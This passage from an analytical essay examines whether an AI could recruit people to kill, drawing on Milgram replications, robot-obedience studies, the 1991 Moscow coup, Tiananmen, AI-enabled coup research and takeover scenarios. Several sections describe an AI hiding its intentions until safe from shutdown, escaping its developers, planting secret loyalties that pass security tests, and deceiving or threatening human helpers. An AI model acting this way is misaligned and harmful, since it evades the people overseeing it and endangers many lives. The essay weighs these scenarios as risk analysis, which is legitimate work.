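Ethics committees would no longer allow the full experiment, so Jerry Burger ran a shorter version, published in 2009. He stopped it at 150 volts because 79% of the people who passed that point in Milgram's studies had continued to the end. Of Burger's 40 participants, 28 (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's closest equivalent. If 79% of those 28 had continued to the end, the overall rate would have been about 55%. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues used a similar short procedure in Poland for *Would You Deliver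 an Electric Shock in 2015?*, and 90% of their participants pressed every button.

### What the participants believed

Many of Milgram's participants may have seen through the deception. In his follow-up survey, only 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and the figure was about 48% among those who went to the end. In 2020, the psychologist Gina Perry and her colleagues re-examined an unpublished analysis from his archive and also found that believers tended to stop sooner. The 65% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. But even if all the doubters were left out, the rate would be far above the 1% the students predicted.

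The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher accept that people went on, but argue that they did so because they identified with the experimenter and thought they were helping with worthwhile science, not out of blind obedience. Burger's experiment provides some support, because everyone who heard the last of his four prompts refused to continue. That prompt, which told participants they had no other choice, was the most like an order. Hollis Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, similarly asks whether participants still believed, as the shocks grew stronger, that a real study of learning justified giving them.

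If Haslam and Reicher are right, an AI would have to convince people that its cause was good, and giving orders would achieve little. That is harder for a stranger on the internet than for a scientist at Yale. The experimenter also assured participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage, so even those who believed everything they were told had agreed only to cause pain, not to kill.

### When a machine is in charge

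Few experiments have tested whether people obey a machine that tells them to do something wrong, and no published one seems to have tested anything close to killing. In the newest test of robot authority, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) gave people a boring job supervised by a humanoid robot or a human. Their university, SWPS, reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. People also worked more slowly for the robot. In other experiments, people were more willing to follow unethical instructions from a human manager than from an AI one.

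An earlier study was closer to Milgram's experiment. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a robot told 20 people to give shocks to someone in the next room, and a professor gave the same instructions to another 20. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons, the last of which stood for 150 volts.

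With groups this small, the true rate for the robot could be from about 70% to 99%, so the study can't establish that robots have as much authority as professors. The participants had also come to a university laboratory, where they could assume that responsible people had approved the robot's instructions. An AI that contacted someone unexpectedly would not have a university's backing.

In other experiments, the human was in charge. Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, and some could have an AI report for them. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* puts the figure at about 75% for people who had to write explicit rules for the AI. Fewer than one in five stayed honest when they could give the AI a vague goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy. Zoe Rahwan, one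 of the researchers, said that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions.

These people were using an AI to cheat for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about people whom an AI hires to hurt someone. They do suggest how a human might come to approve a harmful plan without explicitly asking for it. The AI would also be unlikely to object. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave 11 AI models the teacher's role in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, and most of the models reached or came close to the last switch.

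### What an AI would have to reproduce

These cases show that p is not always tiny. It was perhaps 80% to 90% in one German battalion and, if Straus is right, at least 14% among Hutu men. But the killers were responding to conditions that would be hard for an AI to create.

Legitimate authority is probably the hardest to obtain. Trapp could truthfully tell his men that the order came from the highest level. An AI could pretend to be an official, and people sometimes obey impostors. In 2004 a man telephoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, claimed to be a police officer, and got the staff to strip-search and abuse a teenage employee for hours. The abuse ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the manager on duty checked the caller's story. An impostor who needed thousands of helpers would meet many people who refused or checked. But an AI that gained the support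 of a real government would not have to pretend.

An AI can't be physically present, so it would also need people on the spot. Rwandan militias went from village to village, and the policemen at Józefów could see who stepped forward. An AI could perhaps hire a few armed men to recruit others, as the militias did, but the militias Rogall studied had the authorities' support. In most countries, the police would soon intervene if a gang tried to force villagers to commit murder.

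Peer pressure might be easier for an AI to create, since it could bring like-minded people together online. But people can leave an online group without losing their jobs, their friends or their protection in wartime. The men of Battalion 101 ate, slept and travelled together, which was a large part of why so few of them declined to shoot.

Many societies already have an enemy, so an AI would not need to invent one. It could spread propaganda in a country at war and encourage people already close to violence. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months, but Rwandans and Germans had heard the same message for years from sources they trusted. An AI that reached a large audience for years might be more persuasive than those experiments suggest, though it would have to compete with everyone saying the opposite.

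### Plans that would also kill the helpers

The men who killed in Rwanda and Poland expected their own side to survive. Many Hutus believed, or said they believed, that they were protecting their families from the RPF. Major Trapp, who commanded Police Battalion 101, told his men to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Appeals to protect one's own people make no sense for a plan to kill everyone, because the helper's family would be among the victims.

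Some people have killed their own families at a leader's command. In 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American sect, died at Jonestown in Guyana. Most died from poison, which parents gave to their children. But they had lived for months in an isolated settlement under a leader many had followed for years, and armed guards surrounded them.

The appeals could work for a plan that killed a million people in a single country or ethnic group. They could also work for a plan to kill everyone if the helpers misunderstood it. Someone who hates an enemy might agree to release a disease if he believed it would stay within the enemy's borders, or that his own people had a vaccine. He would know he was helping to kill, but not that his own people would be among the victims. Scruples about murder would not stop him, and concern for his family would stop him only if he knew enough about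 diseases to doubt what the AI had told him.

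## Soldiers who refused orders, and machines that could replace them

The governments of Rwanda and Nazi Germany found enough people to do their killing. Other rulers have sent soldiers against civilians, but the soldiers did not want to fire. In Moscow in 1991 this reluctance helped end a coup, but in Beijing in 1989 a general's refusal did not stop the army. Refusal can stop a plan only if nobody else will do the killing, and the recruitment argument also depends on machines being unable to do it.

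### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, a committee of senior Soviet officials announced that it had taken power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Its leaders included Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister. They sent hundreds of tanks and thousands of soldiers into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Soviet republic of Russia, organised resistance from the Russian parliament building, known as the White House.

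The journalist David Satter describes what happened next in Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021). The plotters planned to storm the White House, with the KGB's elite Alpha unit leading the attack. Nobody doubted that Alpha could take the building in 15 to 30 minutes, but by the night of 20 August about 100,000 civilians surrounded it, and members of the unit feared a massacre. They also distrusted their superiors, because the KGB had concealed the unit's part in the January attack on a television tower in Vilnius, where 14 Lithuanians and one Alpha member died. The unit's members told their commander they would not storm the White House.

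Other units could still have attacked. But shortly after midnight three civilians died in a clash with troops near the US embassy, and Yazov's aides warned him of a "sea of blood". Yazov pulled the army out, the interior ministry's troops followed, and Kryuchkov cancelled the operation.

### How many officers really refused

The plotters would not put their orders in writing, and The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) reports that officers suspected they would be blamed for any bloodshed. According to the same article, Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, said that a deputy defence minister told him on the first evening to arrest Yeltsin, and that he and all his deputies refused, although they knew they could face a military tribunal. He then called Alpha's commander, who agreed to hold back too.

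Grachev had good reason to tell the story that way, since he became a deputy defence minister after the coup failed. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the US National Defense University, points out that he had helped plan the coup. On 20 August he attended the meeting that prepared the attack on the White House, and another participant said that nobody there refused his task. Grachev testified that he had thought the attack a "dubious idea" but had kept his opinion to himself.

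According to the same study, few troops defected to Yeltsin, and Yazov never gave the final order to advance because he was deterred by the size of the crowd and the risk of civil war. Commanders had been willing to move soldiers into the city but balked at using them against people who resisted.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The crowd could not have held off Alpha by force, so it protected the White House only because soldiers and their commanders didn't want to kill so many people. Yazov shared that reluctance, and had said at the start that he would not be a Pinochet. Obedient machines could have replaced the men of Alpha, but somebody would still have had to order the massacre, and an AI in charge might not hesitate as Yazov did.

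### Guessing what the others will do

Each officer in Moscow also had to guess what the rest of the army would do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh uses such guesses to explain why coups succeed or fail. As War on the Rocks summarises his theory, people back the side they expect their peers to back, even if they dislike that side. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his supporters were better at convincing officers that the army was changing sides.

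During the 1991 coup in Moscow, the defenders of the White House persuaded a major to move six tanks, none of which had ammunition, close to the building. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* reports that officers among the defenders then rang friends in the military and told them that part of the Tamanskaya division had changed sides. This spread panic in the Defence Ministry. Some American officials, quoted in Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup*, thought that the plotters had intended to storm the building until paratroopers under Alexander Lebed in effect joined its defences. The plotters controlled television but made poor use of it. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* recalls that, after announcing the new government, television showed *Swan Lake* in a continuous loop.

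The Strategy Bridge calls the Soviet coup a "least-likely" case for Singh's theory, meaning one where we would expect the theory to work badly. That makes its fit with the coup more impressive, though fear of bloodshed also explains much of the behaviour.

### Beijing, 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units. A six-hour video of his secret trial appeared online in November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Human Rights in China then published an English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

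On 18 May 1989, Xu's superiors summoned him from hospital and told him to send 15,000 armed troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing to impose martial law on a city full of protesters. Xu objected that this was a mass political movement and that the leaders should settle it politically. If they had to use the army, he suggested keeping it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He asked how soldiers could carry out such a task when good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds. He refused to lead the troops and said that his superiors, who had appointed him, could also dismiss him.

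But Xu did pass the order on, by telephoning the 38th Army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi. Wang testified that Xu said he could not command and left the others to decide who would. At his trial, Xu argued that he had not obstructed the unit. He said he had thought it should carry out the order but was personally unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and asked the court to treat it as less serious than inciting others to disobey.

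NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* reports that the army dismissed Xu, and that about two weeks later troops entered the capital and opened fire on civilians. Xu went to prison for five years, and the 38th Army took part in the crackdown under other officers. Historians hold it responsible for much of the killing on the western route into the city. Estimates of the total dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

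Seven retired senior officers also signed a letter against bringing the army into Beijing, and crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter on 20 May. But China had about two dozen group armies, and its leaders used the next two weeks to bring in more soldiers. In Moscow, the plotters were divided, had few units suited to the assault and were trying to act within a single night.

### When a refusal is enough

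A short calculation shows how much replacements matter. Suppose that each of n units refuses with probability f, independently of the others. If a plan needs all of them, it fails when at least one refuses:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If any one of them could do the job alone, the plan fails only when all of them refuse:

chance of failure = f^n

If each of ten units has an independent 30% chance of refusing, a plan that needs all ten fails about 97% of the time, while a plan that needs only one fails about six times in a million. Beijing was closer to the second case because the leaders didn't need any particular general.

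However, refusals are rarely independent. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person acts once enough others have. If the first of a hundred officers will refuse even if nobody else does, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, all hundred end up refusing. But if the second officer needs to see two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses, even though the other ninety-nine officers are the same as before.

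The officers must also learn about one another's refusals. Grachev said that he had told Alpha's commander about his own refusal. Xu refused in a conference room. Leaflets in Tiananmen Square praised him as a hero, but other commanders could also learn that he had lost his post.

An AI that hired strangers separately could keep them from knowing that others had refused. Refusals would hinder it more if it needed people to act together.

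### Coups without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let someone seize power without other people's cooperation. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to help him or at least stand aside. If AI systems could do their jobs, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to take over a country, including an established democracy.

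They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could make its AI secretly loyal to himself, so that military robots passed their security tests and turned against the government after it deployed them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skills in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons development to gain power until they could stage a coup.

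The first route is difficult because others have to let the leader automate the army. Legislators would have to fund it and officers would have to accept it. They might recognise the danger, but they might also agree for ordinary reasons, such as saving soldiers' lives or keeping up with a rival country. The second route avoids this difficulty because the loyalty is hidden, but it depends on inspectors missing it.

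Another objection is that a partly automated army still has many human soldiers who could resist.

The plotters in Moscow needed only enough force to take one building in half an hour, so machines would have had to replace only the unit that refused, not the whole Soviet army. Holding the country afterwards would have been much harder, because the remaining soldiers could have fought back and civil servants could have stopped work.

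Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones, and that governments buy from several independent suppliers. Multiple suppliers would help because copies of one AI would probably all obey or all refuse an order, whereas soldiers each decide for themselves. A well-trained AI might refuse an illegal order more reliably than Alpha did, but if its developers had made a mistake in training it, every copy might obey.

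*AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, not about an AI that acts for itself. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper thought that such a coup would make it more likely that an AI would seize power for itself, because the coup leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. The commenter granted that if the AI handed power to the leader as instructed, this would be some evidence of obedience. But it would be weak evidence of what the AI would do later, when nobody could overrule it.

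### Allies among governments

An AI might also get its soldiers from a government. Carl Shulman told Patel that countries behind in the AI race, or isolated like North Korea, might give up a lot for the most advanced systems. An AI that had escaped its developer could offer them technology in return for workers, server farms and robot factories. It could provide some benefits immediately as proof, and warn each government that a rival might accept the offer if it refused. It could also threaten leaders personally or threaten their populations with biological weapons.

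Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small force with better weapons won over peoples who resented Aztec rule. These allies did most of the fighting, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. An AI might need fewer allies than the Spanish did if it made each of them much stronger. For example, he thinks American forces in the first and second Iraq wars inflicted about a hundred casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed.

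Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman said one might hope so, but thought that the combination of threats, rewards and skilful argument would be hard to resist. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had defeated a far better armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces had operated under ethical and political constraints, whereas an AI could watch a whole population through phones and cameras.

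The Mexican example is good evidence that people will help a dangerous outsider against an enemy they already hate. It is weaker evidence about an AI with no forces of its own, because the Spanish had soldiers in Mexico whose strength their allies could see. Shulman's scenario also starts with AIs that have defeated their developers' controls and become extremely capable. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in four or one in five.

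If such a bargain worked, the government's soldiers would be following its orders, often without knowing that an AI was behind them.

### Hundreds of millions of AIs

Holden Karnofsky's argument depends more on the number of AIs than on extreme intelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

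People could still switch those computers off, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a site that is safe from shutdown. They might use deception, payment or threats to get a few people to rent property and servers for them, or hide their activity inside a company's own data centre. He compares them to rebels who avoid doomed attacks and wait until they can act together.

His AIs would not need human consent in the end, but they would probably need some human help at the beginning. Renting a building looks like ordinary business, so it would suit unwitting helpers. The argument is weaker in moving from hundreds of millions of remote workers to physical force. Those workers could design weapons and direct robots, but someone would first have to build the robots.

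### Control before killing

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory used the Dutch surrender of 1940 to argue that an AI could take control first and kill later.

The occupation that followed supports the group more strongly than the surrender does. The occupiers left most of the Dutch administration in place. Dutch officials registered the country's Jews, Dutch police helped to round them up, and Dutch railways carried them to a transit camp and on to the German border. The Nazis murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Because they controlled the country, they had the help of thousands of people without having to recruit them one by one. Workers in Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution in February 1941, but the Germans suppressed the strike within days.

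The killing still required German forces to crush resistance and camp staff elsewhere to carry out the murders. An AI could follow the same sequence if it first obtained an army, from a government or from factories. The Dutch case therefore makes control look more dangerous but no easier to achieve.

### What machines can already do

Armed machines can already attack without a person steering them. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack targets without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that such a drone had killed anyone by itself. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

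Machines can also replace infantry for some tasks. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. But people controlled those machines remotely, and others had to build, charge and load them.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 also shows how much human work a drone strike can require. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than 18 months to prepare. Lorries carried the drones deep into Russia, and the drivers reportedly did not know what was inside. Piloting might be the first job in such an operation that an AI could take over. Larger drones can need even more support. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

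Automation is further along in factories in some respects. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has long run a plant where robots make other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. But most industrial robots repeat a narrow task in a space engineers have set up for them, and people still supply and repair them.

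Laboratories also combine automation with manual work. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on robotic equipment. The system made the decisions, but people moved the sample plates by hand. Someone who only moves plates may not know what the experiment is for, so even a partly automated laboratory could have no scientist who would become suspicious of a harmful experiment.

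### Repairs and supplies

An AI that wanted to survive without people would need far more than weapons. In the United States alone, more than 100,000 people install and repair electric power lines. Data centres need replacement parts, and just one machine that makes the most advanced chips contains over 100,000 components from suppliers in many countries. No existing group of robots can do all that work.

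People who study AI takeover disagree about how many robots an AI would need to start with. Some think one capable robot could scavenge parts from an abandoned civilisation, build a second, and keep going. Others reply that each improvised robot would be less reliable than the last, and that the first would wear out long before the robots could make new chips. The second view seems more plausible with anything like current technology, since nobody has shown that robots can maintain themselves and their supply chain even with a working economy around them.

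An AI whose only aim was mass death would need machines only for the tasks that people refused to do. The soldiers in Moscow were willing to drive tanks into the city but not to attack the crowd. A mechanic who services a drone or an electrician who repairs a substation may see nothing wrong with the job. Such workers could strike once they learned what the AI was doing, but they would need to act before the attack, and cutting the AI's power might also cut power to homes and hospitals.
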